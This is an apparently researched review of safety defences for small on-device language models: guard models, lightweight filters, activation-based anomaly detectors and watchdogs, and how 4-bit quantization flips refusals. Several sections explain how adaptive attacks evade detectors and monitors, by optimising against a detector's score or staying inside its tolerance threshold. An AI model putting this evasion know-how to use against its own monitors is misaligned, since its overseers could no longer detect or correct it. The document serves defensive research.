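Measurements on a smaller pair of models agree with the estimate for memory and computation. In *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) paired a one-billion-parameter Llama model with a guard of the same size. Adding the guard raised the computation per generated token from 2.1 to 4.6 billion operations and doubled the memory requirement. The share of replies to harmful requests that a larger guard judged safe rose from 71% to 99%.

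Even a guard as large as the main model may not be good enough, because both are small. Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor with three sizes of Qwen3, an openly released model family. The version with 0.6 billion weights wrongly flagged 62.57% of the clean data. When it reasoned first, it instead missed 75.71% of the contaminated data. The eight-billion-weight version missed 26.59% without reasoning and 15.78% with it. Only the 32-billion-weight version made almost no errors, and its weights would need 16 GB at 4 bits each.

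A three-billion-weight guard would probably perform somewhere between the two smaller versions, and these were standard attacks, not ones designed to evade the guard. Training a guard for the task might help, since Shi and colleagues only gave their models instructions. A small main model may also be unable to carry out the extra computation that some attacks require, which would protect it by accident. Fairoze and colleagues attacked large chat systems, so their results do not show whether this happens on a phone.

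### Filters designed for small devices

Other researchers have looked for protection that needs far fewer resources than a second language model. *LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) puts a very small text classifier in front of the main model. *MOMAT* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares each prompt with a large database of harmful and harmless examples. Alfarra and colleagues train the main model to imitate a model with a guard, so the phone doesn't have to run the guard.

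| Proposal | What it adds to the device | Measured cost | Main safety result | Attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLMGuard | Classifier with 15 million weights | About 135 milliseconds per prompt on three phones | At least 87% fewer unsafe replies on average | Direct requests and two existing jailbreak methods |
| MOMAT | Encoder with 300 million weights, detector with about one million, and the database | About 150 milliseconds per prompt for the database search on a Raspberry Pi 5 | Attack success rate reduced from 28–68.2% to 0% | Two fixed collections of harmful requests |
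| Soft prompts | 100 learned vectors | Under 10% more computation and under 1% more memory | Safety score about 20% higher on two of the models | Fixed collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks |

None of the attacks in the table took the defence into account, so the results are all static ones.

LiteLMGuard is small enough for almost any phone, and Nakka and colleagues tested it with seven language models of 1.9 to 3.8 billion weights. It was trained on prompts written by GPT-4o, half of which a model should answer and half of which it should refuse. It classified 97.75% of similar prompts correctly. The team also reports a filtering accuracy of 94% on two independent collections, but both contain only harmful requests. A filter that blocked every prompt would have scored 100% on them, so this figure does not measure false alarms.

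The threat model is also narrow. Nakka and colleagues consider a user who downloads a tampered model, finds that it answers harmful questions, and asks them without a jailbreak. That user owns the phone and could presumably run the same model in an app without the filter.

The two jailbreak methods in the tests were designed to fool language models and did not target the filter. An attacker who adapted to the filter could test wordings very quickly. At 135 milliseconds each, 300 tries take about 40 seconds on a phone, and the filter has only 15 million weights, so it would run much faster on an ordinary computer.

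MOMAT's encoder turns each prompt into a list of 1,024 numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software finds the closest examples in each section of the database, and the detector uses their similarity to the prompt to estimate the probability of harm. If the estimate reaches the threshold, MOMAT selects a safe response instead of passing the prompt on.

In tests on two 4-bit models with seven billion weights each, MOMAT stopped every attack without increasing refusals of harmless questions. The test was fairly demanding because Li and colleagues chose harmless questions on the same subjects as the harmful ones. But the encoder is openly available, so an attacker could use it to search for a harmful request whose encoding resembles those of harmless examples, without access to the victim's phone.

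The hardware requirements are larger than the detector's one million weights suggest. At four bytes per number, the 162,084 entries in the timing test take up about 0.66 GB, more than a one-billion-weight guard stored at 4 bits per weight. The Raspberry Pi kept only about 2 MB of the entries in memory at a time, which saves memory but means loading the rest repeatedly. The 150 milliseconds also exclude the encoder's running time. Li and colleagues propose a chip that does the comparisons inside its memory. In simulation, it finishes 100 searches in about 3.2 microseconds, but ordinary phones have no such chip.

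Soft prompts avoid most of these drawbacks. A soft prompt is a series of learned vectors, in the same form as the model's usual input embeddings, that the software places before the user's text. During training, a guard judges the model's original replies. Training adjusts the vectors so that the model keeps the replies the guard considers safe and refuses instead of giving the others.

On a recent phone, this reduced accuracy on school mathematics from 52.5% to 48.5% and on following instructions from 68.9% to 65.4%. It also recovered only part of the guard's protection. On a collection of known jailbreaks, the safety score improved by little more than 5%. A larger, related guard scored the results, so it may have missed some of the same unsafe replies as the guard used in training.

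Alfarra and colleagues give a mathematical guarantee for how closely the trained model imitates the original pair. Let *p* be the probabilities of different replies from the model with its guard, and *q* the probabilities from the model with the soft prompt. For any score *φ* between −1 and 1, such as 1 for a safe reply and 0 for an unsafe one:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{p}[\varphi] - \mathbb{E}_{q}[\varphi]\big| \le 2\,D_{TV}(p,q)$$

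*D*ₜᵥ is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when no reply is possible under both. If the distance for a prompt is 0.05, the chance of a safe reply can differ by at most 5 percentage points.

This is not a certified defence, because the distance can vary between prompts. The training reduces the average distance over a set of ordinary and harmful requests. An attacker needs only one prompt with a large distance, and can search for it without getting past a filter.

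## Why do anomaly detectors miss attackers who know them?

An anomaly detector can learn from harmless requests alone, whereas a filter such as LiteLMGuard learns from examples of both harmless and harmful ones. The detector can also use far less memory than a guard model, because it often needs only a few measurements from a model that is already running. But it works only if attacks look unusual, and an attacker who knows what it measures can try to make an attack look normal.

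### Where detectors look

Some detectors examine the raw input. A perplexity filter, for example, measures how unlikely a text is under a language model. GCG often produces gibberish, which scores high, but a fluent jailbreak doesn't.

Other detectors examine internal activations. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that jailbreaks shift the activations at particular layers, even when the average activations look much the same as those for harmless prompts. A defence that used these shifts to choose which parts of the model to bypass suppressed 78 of 100 jailbreaks and preserved normal behaviour on 94 of 100 harmless prompts.

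A detector can also run the model on several altered versions of an input and check whether the answers agree, since an attack that depends on exact wording may work on some versions and fail on others. *SALLIE* (2026), which proposes a detector for both text and images, includes a method of this kind among its comparisons. Each extra version requires another run of the model, which is a lot of computation for a phone.

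Finally, a detector can monitor behaviour over time, as MELON does when it compares an agent's actions in two runs. *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026) describes detectors for vehicles and drones with limited computing power. These detectors look for signs such as network intrusions, high uncertainty in the model's predictions and conflicting sensor readings.

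### Distance and threshold

Many detectors turn "unusual" into a distance. Let *z*(*x*) be a list of features that the detector measures for input *x*, such as a few activations. The maker collects harmless inputs and calculates the average list *μ* and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new input is:

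$$M(x) = \sqrt{(z(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z(x)-\mu)}$$

Σ makes a deviation count for more in a feature that normally varies little. The detector flags *x* if *M*(*x*) exceeds a threshold *τ*. If the maker chooses *τ* so that 99% of harmless inputs fall below it, the false-positive rate is 1% for inputs of the same kind.

Suppose a detector on a phone uses two features, each scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over harmless messages. If the features are independent, *M* is the distance from the point (0, 0). If they also follow a normal distribution, the share of harmless messages with *M* above *τ* is *e* to the power −*τ*²/2, so a threshold of 3.03 flags 1% of them.

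Now suppose the assistant obeys a hidden instruction whenever the two features add up to at least 4. An attacker who doesn't know about the detector might push the first feature to 6 and leave the second at 0. The assistant would obey, but the distance is 6 and the detector flags the message. An attacker who knows the detector instead solves:

$$\min_{x} \; M(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(x) \ge g$$

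As before, *G*(*x*) measures how close the model comes to doing what the attacker wants, and *g* is the level at which the attack succeeds. Here *G* is the sum of the two features and *g* is 4. The attacker's best point is (2, 2), at a distance of √8 (about 2.83), so the message gets through. Neither value is unusual by itself, since each feature is 2 or more in about one harmless message in 44.

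With a threshold of 2.5, the detector would have stopped every such attack, because no point that close to the centre has features adding up to 4. Such a detector can be secure if the inputs that cause harm don't overlap with the ones it accepts. Testing it on old attacks reveals little about whether they overlap, because nobody designed those attacks to find an overlap.

### Ten detectors for images

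Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested whether altered images could evade ten proposed detectors. Six detectors were significantly less effective than claimed even against a strong attack that was not designed to evade them. Attacks designed to fool both the classifier and the detector defeated all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

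Some of the differences the detectors relied on were accidental. One detector used a statistical pattern that distinguished altered images of handwritten digits from the originals. Carlini and Wagner traced it to the edges of the images, where pixels in the originals are almost always exactly zero and standard attacks had changed them slightly. The pattern didn't exist in colour photographs, and an attacker could avoid it in the digit images by leaving the edges unchanged.

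Another detector measured how closely an image's activations resembled those of training images with the same label. On digits, evading it took nearly twice as much alteration, enough for people to begin to notice. On photographs, it failed even when the attacker made no effort to evade it, and in 80% of cases it rated the altered photograph as more typical than the original. Keeping the detector's training data secret didn't help on digits, because an attacker with a separate 5% of the data could build a substitute detector and do equally well.

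The best of the ten detectors ran the classifier about 30 times with different parts randomly switched off, and flagged images whose classification varied between runs. It still caught 60% of the images altered by the first adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner then optimised each image to fool many of the random versions at once, and these images evaded the detector 98% of the time. On photographs, this took about five times as much alteration as attacking an undefended classifier, but the changes were still invisible. Thirty runs per image would take too long on most phones and robots.

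### Detectors for language models

Language models have many more internal activations than those classifiers, so there are more places to look for signs of an attack, but there may also be more ways to hide one. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of detector on the activations of Llama-3-8B. The better ones usually caught at least 90% of ordinary jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate. When they added the detector's score to the attack's objective, detection often fell from 100% to zero, while about 90% of the attacks still produced harmful answers.

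Those figures come from attacks that feed invented embeddings straight into the model. Someone who can do that on their own phone can probably switch off the detector too, and an attacker can't send such embeddings to someone else in a message. The team also ran an attack more relevant to prompt injection, which used real tokens and needed only the model's and the detector's scores. It worked less well and was tested on only 20 requests, but it made every detector less reliable.

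Keeping the choice of detector secret may not help much. Attacks optimised against a distance-based detector also fooled some detectors trained to recognise harmful content, though not the other way round. Bailey and colleagues suggest that to evade a distance-based detector, an attack has to move the model's activations in among the harmless ones, where a trained detector does not flag them either.

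The team also retrained a detector after each successful attack. It learned to recognise every earlier attack, but after 70 rounds the attacker could still find a new one. This suggests that a model can produce harmful answers from a great many different activations. It would also explain why Circuit Breakers failed. An attack on that model succeeded for 95% of harmful requests, and the activations it produced evaded many of the detectors, although the team had not optimised the attack for this.

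More recent detectors have had the same problem. HiddenDetect compares the activations at selected layers with a direction associated with refusing a request. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, set HiddenDetect to a 5% false-positive rate and adapted the GCG attack to evade it. The adapted attack both evaded the detector and produced a harmful answer 78% of the time on Llama 2 and 90% of the time on Vicuna, each of which has about seven billion weights.

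The team's own detector, MTK, records how a prompt's nearest neighbours among a set of harmless prompts change from layer to layer. It caught 85% of adaptive attacks on Vicuna. Neighbour rankings change in jumps, like the rounded pixel in the earlier example, so this result may depend heavily on how well the attack approximated them. Zhang and colleagues also report good results on models that take images, but the 85% figure is for Vicuna, which takes only text.

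In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) broke the detector JBShield and then built a stronger one. JBShield's developers had reported an attack success rate of 0% in some settings. The detector flags a prompt only if two scores both exceed their thresholds, so an attacker has to lower only one score. The adapted attack succeeded with up to 53.4% of the prompts it generated for Llama-3-8B, and with up to 64.1% after the researchers recalibrated JBShield.

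Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), proposed as a replacement, uses the Mahalanobis distance with 15 features. Each feature measures how well the activations line up with the model's refusal direction at one of three layers and one of the last five tokens. RTV measures the distance to ordinary harmless prompts and to openly harmful ones, which the model generally refuses anyway, and uses the shorter one. The attacks on JBShield had a median distance of 7.1, compared with 2.7 for both harmless and openly harmful prompts. At a 5% false-positive rate, RTV caught all 164 attacks.

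An attacker with full knowledge of RTV succeeded on only 7% of requests. The attack could make the model comply about 95% of the time, but it rarely evaded detection at the same time. Derya and Sunar argue that the two goals conflict, because suppressing a refusal changes the features that RTV measures. Such a conflict is a better basis for a detector than a difference that happened to appear in old attacks.

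However, 7% may be far from what the best attacker could achieve. RTV caught only 58% of the prompts from PAIR, an older method that uses a language model to rewrite requests in fluent prose and was not designed to evade RTV. An attacker who started from such prompts and kept revising them would probably do better than one who adds optimised tokens.

RTV would fit on almost any phone. It takes its features from the model's ordinary run, and its stored directions for Llama-3-8B take up about 25 KB at two bytes per number. But Derya and Sunar tested it only on that model, and a maker would have to choose new layers for a model of a different depth.

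### Ten false alarms a day

If a phone's assistant handles 1,000 harmless inputs a day, a 1% false-positive rate means 10 false alarms a day. If the phone is attacked once a month, there are about 300 false alarms for each attack. At the same rate, a robot that checks 30 camera images a second would have a false alarm about every three seconds. Few people would tolerate this, so the maker is under pressure to raise the threshold.

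Raising the threshold widens the range of inputs an attacker can use without being flagged. The table continues the two-feature example, in which the attack works if the feature values add up to at least 4.

| Threshold | False-positive rate | False alarms per 1,000 harmless inputs | Highest sum of features that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 4.4% | 44 | 3.5 |
| 3.03 | 1% | 10 | 4.3 |
| 3.5 | 0.2% | 2 | 4.9 |
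| 4.2 | 0.015% | 0.15 (about one a week at 1,000 inputs a day) | 5.9 |

The only threshold in the table that stops the attack produces 44 false alarms a day. At the threshold that produces one a week, an attacker can succeed without finding the exact best point.

RTV shows the same effect with real data. When Derya and Sunar reduced its false-positive rate from 5% to 1%, detection fell from 100% to 81.1%. RTV then missed 31 of the 164 attacks, even though none were designed to evade it. Derya and Sunar don't report an adaptive attack at the 1% setting, but one would presumably succeed more than 7% of the time.

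Very low false-positive rates are also hard to measure. Derya and Sunar calibrated RTV on 200 prompts, and Zhang and colleagues set their thresholds with 200 harmless ones. With 200 prompts, a 1% threshold depends on the two most unusual prompts. Checking a rate of one in 7,000, or one false alarm a week, would take tens of thousands of harmless inputs.

Those inputs also have to resemble what owners type. Zhang and colleagues point out that detectors often flag harmless questions containing alarming words, such as a shopkeeper's question about how shoplifters work. A detector that rarely flags general test questions could still flag this shopkeeper's questions every day.

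### Tolerance for different hardware

A maker who ships one detector on many devices needs a still looser threshold. Different processors round intermediate results differently, so the same model can produce slightly different activations for the same input. Suppose that, in the example, this shifts the average of harmless messages by 0.5 on a second phone. The maker can guarantee that the second phone has no more false alarms than the first by raising the shared threshold from 3.03 to 3.53. But this also lets an attacker on the first phone reach a sum of 5.0 instead of 4.3. The maker could set a separate threshold for each processor, but would have to calibrate and test each one.

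Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spots of Detection*, tested how much harm an attacker can do while staying within a detector's tolerance. They studied distributed inference, in which several computers, called workers, each run part of a model too big for any one of them. A detector called a watchdog compares the workers' activations with reference values, and it has to accept small differences because honest workers may use different hardware. Each model in the experiments had 27 to 31 billion weights and ran across five workers. The team used data-centre and workstation graphics processors, although they mention a system that divides a model among phones.

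The team measured the difference between activations *h*ₐ and *h*ᵦ from two kinds of processor as:

$$\frac{\lVert h_b-h_a\rVert}{\lVert h_a\rVert}$$

The double bars mean the overall size of a list of numbers. For 90% of the inputs, the difference after the first worker was at most 0.38% for Gemma, 0.46% for Qwen and 0.88% for Muse.

A single malicious worker then changed its activations by no more than these amounts, choosing the changes to make the model stop before answering. This reduced the share of tasks the models completed from 71–98%, depending on the model and benchmark, to at most 10%. Random changes of the same size had little effect, so a tolerance that is safe for accidental errors can be unsafe against deliberate ones. The attacker had the whole model's weights and knew how it was divided among the workers, but didn't know which watchdog was in use.

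The table shows how four watchdogs performed when the first worker was malicious. Each cell gives the results for Qwen, Muse and Gemma in that order.

| Watchdog | Honest runs rejected | Attacked runs rejected | Attacked runs in which it blamed the right worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopLoc | 0%, 0%, 0% | 48%, 0%, 100% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| SENTINEL | 88%, 2%, 71% | 96%, 2%, 68% | 0%, 0%, 6% |
| Activation-DiFR | 0%, 0%, 0% | 99%, 99%, 100% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
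| TAO | 0%, 0%, 0% | 96%, 48%, 100% | 0%, 0%, 100% |

In ten of the 12 combinations, the watchdog never identified the malicious worker, even though the test specified where to look. Shi and colleagues emphasise this failure because a worker that nobody identifies can keep sabotaging requests. Detection alone was more successful. Activation-DiFR rejected nearly every attacked run and no honest ones, because the small change had grown by the time it reached the final worker. A phone that runs the whole model has no other workers to identify, so detecting the problem would be enough. However, the phone would need trusted reference values, and computing those could mean running the model a second time.

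TAO's success on Gemma suggests that detectors could tighten their tolerance by checking how differences are distributed as well as how large they are. In Gemma, 1% of the activation dimensions typically accounted for 86.6% of the honest variation, compared with 14.7% in Muse. TAO could therefore reject changes on Gemma that were small in total but in unusual dimensions. It always identified the malicious worker when that worker was first or last, but in only 30% of runs when it was third.

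Shi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, checking each worker's calculation on the inputs it actually received. Honest workers would then be less likely to be blamed for errors passed on to them. But the check would still miss a malicious worker whose own change is within the tolerance, and it would need space to store the full activations.

The malicious worker could also alter activations directly, whereas someone who sends a message to a phone can only choose the text. The experiments therefore don't show that the sender could exploit such small differences.

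### How much detectors still help

An anomaly detector can still be useful because many attackers will reuse a published jailbreak without adapting it. The detectors that Bailey and colleagues tested caught most attacks of this kind. They also need few resources to run when they use activations that the model has already computed.

The best evidence for a large benefit against adaptive attackers comes from RTV. Its strongest attacker averaged 514.5 optimisation steps, 13 times the average of 39.6 for the attack on JBShield. This ratio is hard to interpret because the researchers stopped each attempt at 600 steps, and most attempts reached that limit or came close. Successful attempts averaged 181 steps, between four and five times as many as the attack on JBShield. The failed attempts might have succeeded after a few thousand more steps, or they might never have succeeded.

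Carlini and Wagner's results vary just as widely. Some of the ten detectors they tested made the attacker alter an image only about 10% more, while the one that uses 30 random runs made the attacker alter photographs five times as much. Neither the number of optimisation steps nor the amount of pixel change directly measures the time or money an attacker would need against a phone.

Detectors may help more when the attacker needs the model to do something difficult. Bailey and colleagues tried to make a model write database queries while evading a detector that looked for them. The model still wrote queries, but more of them were wrong. Evading a detector might similarly cause more errors when an injection has to guide an assistant through a long series of precise actions than when it needs only one short reply.

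The attacker also pays the extra cost only once for each build, however many phones run it.

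## Does a defence survive quantization and a change of hardware?

Attackers have to adapt to each build of a model, but developers also have to defend each one. Developers usually train and test a model at 16 bits per weight. A phone runs a smaller copy, often at 4 bits, on a chip that may calculate a little differently from the developers' computers. Both differences slightly change the values the model computes, and sometimes change whether it refuses a request.

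### How rounding works

Quantization replaces each weight *w* with the nearest of a few allowed values. A common method splits the weights into groups, for example of 64, and spaces the allowed values evenly between the smallest and largest weights in the group. With *b* bits per weight there are 2ᵇ values, and the calculation is:

$$s = \frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{2^b-1}, \qquad q = \text{round}\!\left(\frac{w-w_{\min}}{s}\right), \qquad \hat{w} = w_{\min} + s\,q$$

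The device stores the whole number *q* for each weight, and *s* and *w*ₘᵢₙ once for each group. It then calculates with *ŵ* instead of *w*. If *s* and *w*ₘᵢₙ take 16 bits each, they add half a bit per weight, so a 4-bit model with three billion weights needs about 1.7 GB instead of 1.5 GB.

Suppose the weights in a group range from −0.30 to 0.45, and one of them is 0.137. At 4 bits there are 16 allowed values, spaced 0.75 / 15 = 0.05 apart. The weight is 8.74 steps above the minimum, which rounds to 9, so the device uses −0.30 + 9 × 0.05 = 0.15, an error of 0.013. At 8 bits the same weight becomes about 0.138, and at 2 bits, with only four allowed values, it becomes 0.20.

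If safety training had raised this weight from 0.131 to 0.137, both values would round to 0.15 at 4 bits, and the training would have no effect on it. Across many weights, though, rounding tends to preserve the overall effect of training while adding errors to it. If the weights each rise by 0.006 and the allowed values are 0.05 apart, about 12% of the weights cross to the next allowed value and rise by the full 0.05, so the average rise is still 0.006.

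### Decisions near a boundary

Those errors matter most when the model is close to undecided. Let *m* be the model's score for refusing a request minus its score for complying, so that it refuses if *m* is positive. Quantization changes the margin to *m* + *ε*, and the decision flips if *ε* is large enough to change the sign. If *ε* follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of *σ*, the probability of a flip is:

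$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A decision with a margin of 0.5*σ* flips 31% of the time, one with 2*σ* flips 2.3% of the time, and one with 4*σ* almost never flips. A plainly harmful request probably has a large margin, but a jailbreak works by reducing it. A tester who uses only plainly harmful requests may therefore see no difference between two builds that respond differently to jailbreaks.

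*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested this formula on reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, between 88.9% and 100% of the flipped decisions had an original margin below 2*σ*. Overall accuracy can hide these flips because some correct a mistake and others introduce one. In one three-billion-weight reward model, 2.68% of decisions flipped, but accuracy fell by only 0.34 points, which could easily be chance. According to *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), Dutta and colleagues had earlier explained flips in terms of margins, based on six quantization schemes and several ways of removing parts of a model.

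Errors that average zero may not be the whole explanation. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues proposing that quantization shrinks margins roughly in proportion to their size. A smaller margin doesn't flip a decision by itself, but it gives an attacker less to overcome.

A language model also chooses many tokens in each reply. Whether it refuses depends heavily on the first few, so changing one token near the start can turn a refusal into an answer, or the reverse.

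### Three small chat models at 4 bits

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) measured how quantization affects refusals by comparing 4-bit copies of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B with the 16-bit originals. Each comparison was between two versions of a model replying to the same prompt.

Kaya ran two tests. In the forced start, the model received one of 562 harmful requests with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and Kaya checked whether it continued with harmful content. In the free start, the model received one of 400 jailbreak prompts and began the reply itself. A larger language model judged the replies. For the forced start, Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand without seeing which build had produced each reply.

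An 8-bit copy of each model served as a control. In the forced start, only 7 to 35% of the copy's replies matched the original's token for token, and the judge's verdict changed for 3 to 10% of requests. But almost as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other, so the share of harmful replies moved by at most 1.2 percentage points. A changed verdict on a single request is therefore poor evidence that a build has become less safe.

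Two of the models changed at 4 bits, one giving more harmful replies and the other fewer. In the forced-start test, Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful content for 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0%. On 101 requests, only one of the two builds gave a reply that was judged harmful. It was the 4-bit build in 68 cases and the original in 33, whereas we would expect an even split if quantization had no overall effect. In the free-start test, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreaks, down from 45.0%. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test. On an earlier set of 200 jailbreaks, its 4-bit build had seemed to comply 10 points more often than the original, but the difference shrank to 3.8 points on the 400 new ones.

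The 4-bit Llama also refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, up from 9.5%, so it was not simply safer. Kaya had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main results.

The size of Qwen2.5-3B's change is uncertain. Based on the hand labels, it was 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Many replies reached the length limit just as they began to comply, and the judge often counted these as harmless. The forced start measures how fragile refusals are. It isn't a realistic attack on a phone, because someone who holds the weights could remove the safety training directly.

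### Does the pattern of errors matter?

A 4-bit build contains one particular pattern of rounding errors. To test whether this pattern caused the changes or whether any errors of the same size would have done so, Kaya added artificial errors to the 16-bit models. Three versions of each model used the real errors shuffled within their groups, and three used random noise of the same overall size. Another version reversed every error, so the weight in the earlier example would change from 0.137 to 0.124 instead of 0.15. Of the last two versions, one halved the real errors and the other doubled them.

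The table gives the change from the original in percentage points. A positive number means more harmful or compliant replies. AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to choose the rounded values. MXFP4 is a 4-bit floating-point format, and Q4_K_M is a format from llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers.

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | +0.7 | −1.3 |
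| Standard 4-bit | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | Build failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| Average of six shuffled or random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Mirrored errors | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the real errors | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double the real errors | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The random errors had an average effect close to zero, while the effect of the real errors grew with their size and seemed to reverse with their sign, although neither mirrored result is statistically clear by itself. Kaya concludes that each change came from the specific rounding errors. This is convincing for Qwen2.5-3B, but for Llama-3.2-3B the three shuffled versions averaged −4.8 points, about half the real change, so part of the effect may come from the sizes of the errors within each group rather than their exact arrangement.

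Random errors can be harmful even though their average effect is near zero, because a maker ships only one build. Individual random versions of Llama-3.2-3B moved by as much as 7.3 points in one direction and 6.5 in the other.

Ordinary checks would not have caught these changes. With half the real errors, Llama-3.2-3B gave a set of harmless replies almost the same probability as the original model did, but it complied with jailbreaks 5.8 points less often. MXFP4 reduced that probability more than any other format, but it left Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start result almost unchanged. The number of bits was no better a guide. A version of Qwen2.5-3B with smaller groups used 5 bits per weight, the same as Q4_K_M, but gave harmful content 4.1 points more often.

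### Good text and lost refusals

Developers often check a quantized model's general quality first and test its safety only if something looks wrong. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested this shortcut on 51 builds of six models, the largest with about seven billion parameters. In nine of the builds, quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, but the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest drop was in a GPTQ build of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, even though its quality score rose by 8.49 points.

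Seven of the nine were among the study's 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. The six Q4_K_M builds each changed by at most 2.73 points on the judge's labels, which agrees with Kaya's results for that format. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six after further checks and does not consider the format safe for every model.

Language models did all the judging. Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 items and agreed with the original judge on 89.9% of them, and none of the dangerous builds changed category. However, for one Q4_K_M build, counting refusals by their typical phrases gave a result 65 points away from the judge's, so the exact size of a loss can depend heavily on the scoring method.

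Neither study found an internal measurement that could replace testing the model's replies. In Kadadekar's quantized builds, the direction in the activations associated with refusal stayed almost the same, with a cosine similarity above 0.97, even when refusals fell sharply. Kaya found that rounding moved the activations along this direction in builds whose behaviour changed and in others whose behaviour did not.

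*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring whether a model recognises danger separately from whether it refuses. Just before the model replies, the method measures which words are most likely to come next, and compares the results for harmful prompts with those for harmless prompts that sound alarming. This could distinguish a build that no longer recognises a dangerous request from one that recognises it but answers anyway, which can't be done from the reply alone.

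### Does quantization always weaken safety?

Papers about small devices often treat loss of safety under compression as a general rule. Li and colleagues present MOMAT as a remedy for "alignment collapse" in quantized models, and *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) concludes that compression "systematically degrades guardrails". Its example is a request that a model refused at 16 bits and answered at 4 bits. Kaya's 8-bit control shows that such flips occur in both directions even when the overall rate stays the same, so an example like this proves little.

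Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto similarly claim in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) that quantization consistently degrades fairness and safety, but their own fairness results are more mixed. For Gemma 7B, a score for unbiased detection of toxic comments fell from 0.487 to 0.412 with AWQ but rose to 0.551 with another method, SmoothQuant. They also describe earlier work in which moderate quantization made models more resistant to jailbreaks, and a study in which it increased resistance to attacks transferred from another model but reduced resistance to direct ones.

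Results conflict even for the same model, Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar's AWQ build refused harmful requests 22.7 percentage points less often than the original, while Kaya's complied with jailbreaks about as often as the original. Both results may be correct. Kadadekar and Kaya made their builds separately, so the rounding errors probably differed. Kadadekar also used plain harmful requests rather than jailbreaks, and the two scored replies differently.

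Incoherent replies complicate the scoring further. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, found that 4-bit quantization raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen3-1.7B fulfilled from 56.67% to 77.56%. But the share of replies stuck in repetition rose from 3% to 42%, so some of the apparent loss of safety may be because the model could no longer write a clear refusal. The larger Qwen3-4B stayed coherent, and its fulfilment rate rose from 14.67% to 19.00% with one 4-bit method but fell to 11.00% with AWQ. These differences are small enough that they could be noise, since the study used 300 requests and reported no confidence intervals.

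Quantization therefore doesn't always weaken safety, but the largest losses in these studies exceed the largest gains. Refusals fell by up to 68 points, while compliance fell by at most 16 points at normal error sizes. The smallest models also seem to lose the most safety. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) tested models on randomly altered prompts and found that 4-bit weights lowered Llama 3's safety score by 10.5%, while moving from a Qwen 2 model with 1.5 billion weights to one with 0.5 billion lowered the score by 23.2%. A manufacturer trying to save memory might therefore lose more safety by choosing a smaller model than by quantizing a larger one.

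### Eight bits, two bits and protected weights

The evidence on 8-bit quantization is more reassuring. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* found that it maintained safety, and Kadadekar's 8-bit builds changed by at most 2.6 points. The survey *LLM Inference Unveiled* (2024) also reports that 8-bit quantization generally does little harm to safety, but that it may make a model more vulnerable to certain jailbreaks. A three-billion-weight model would need about 3.2 GB at 8 bits, nearly twice as much as at 4 bits and a large share of the memory on a 6 GB phone.

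Two-bit storage is riskier if the maker simply rounds a finished model's weights. Kadadekar rejected three of the six builds in a 2-bit format. Apple instead trained its on-device model to tolerate 2-bit storage, so the remaining weights could adjust to the rounding errors. This probably preserves more of the model's abilities, but further training can weaken refusals. Al Hakim and colleagues report that earlier studies found larger safety losses with this kind of training than with ordinary rounding. A maker could repeat the safety training at the end. The published evidence doesn't show how Apple's model compares with its 16-bit original.

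Al Hakim and colleagues propose keeping the weights that matter most for safety at 16 bits. They find these weights by measuring how strongly each one affects the model's loss on a set of harmful requests and subtracting its effect on general text. They report that this reduces the safety lost to quantization without retraining. Keeping 1% of the weights at 16 bits instead of 4 would add only 0.12 bits per weight on average, plus the space needed to record which weights they are. But weights chosen using known harmful requests may not include those that matter for a new jailbreak.

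### Filters and detectors

Rounding can also change the decisions of a defence that runs beside the main model. If a filter blocks messages with a score of at least 0.5, a hostile message that scored 0.52 at 16 bits may score 0.49 at 4 bits and get through. Adjusting the threshold can correct a general shift in the scores, but not a change in which messages score highest.

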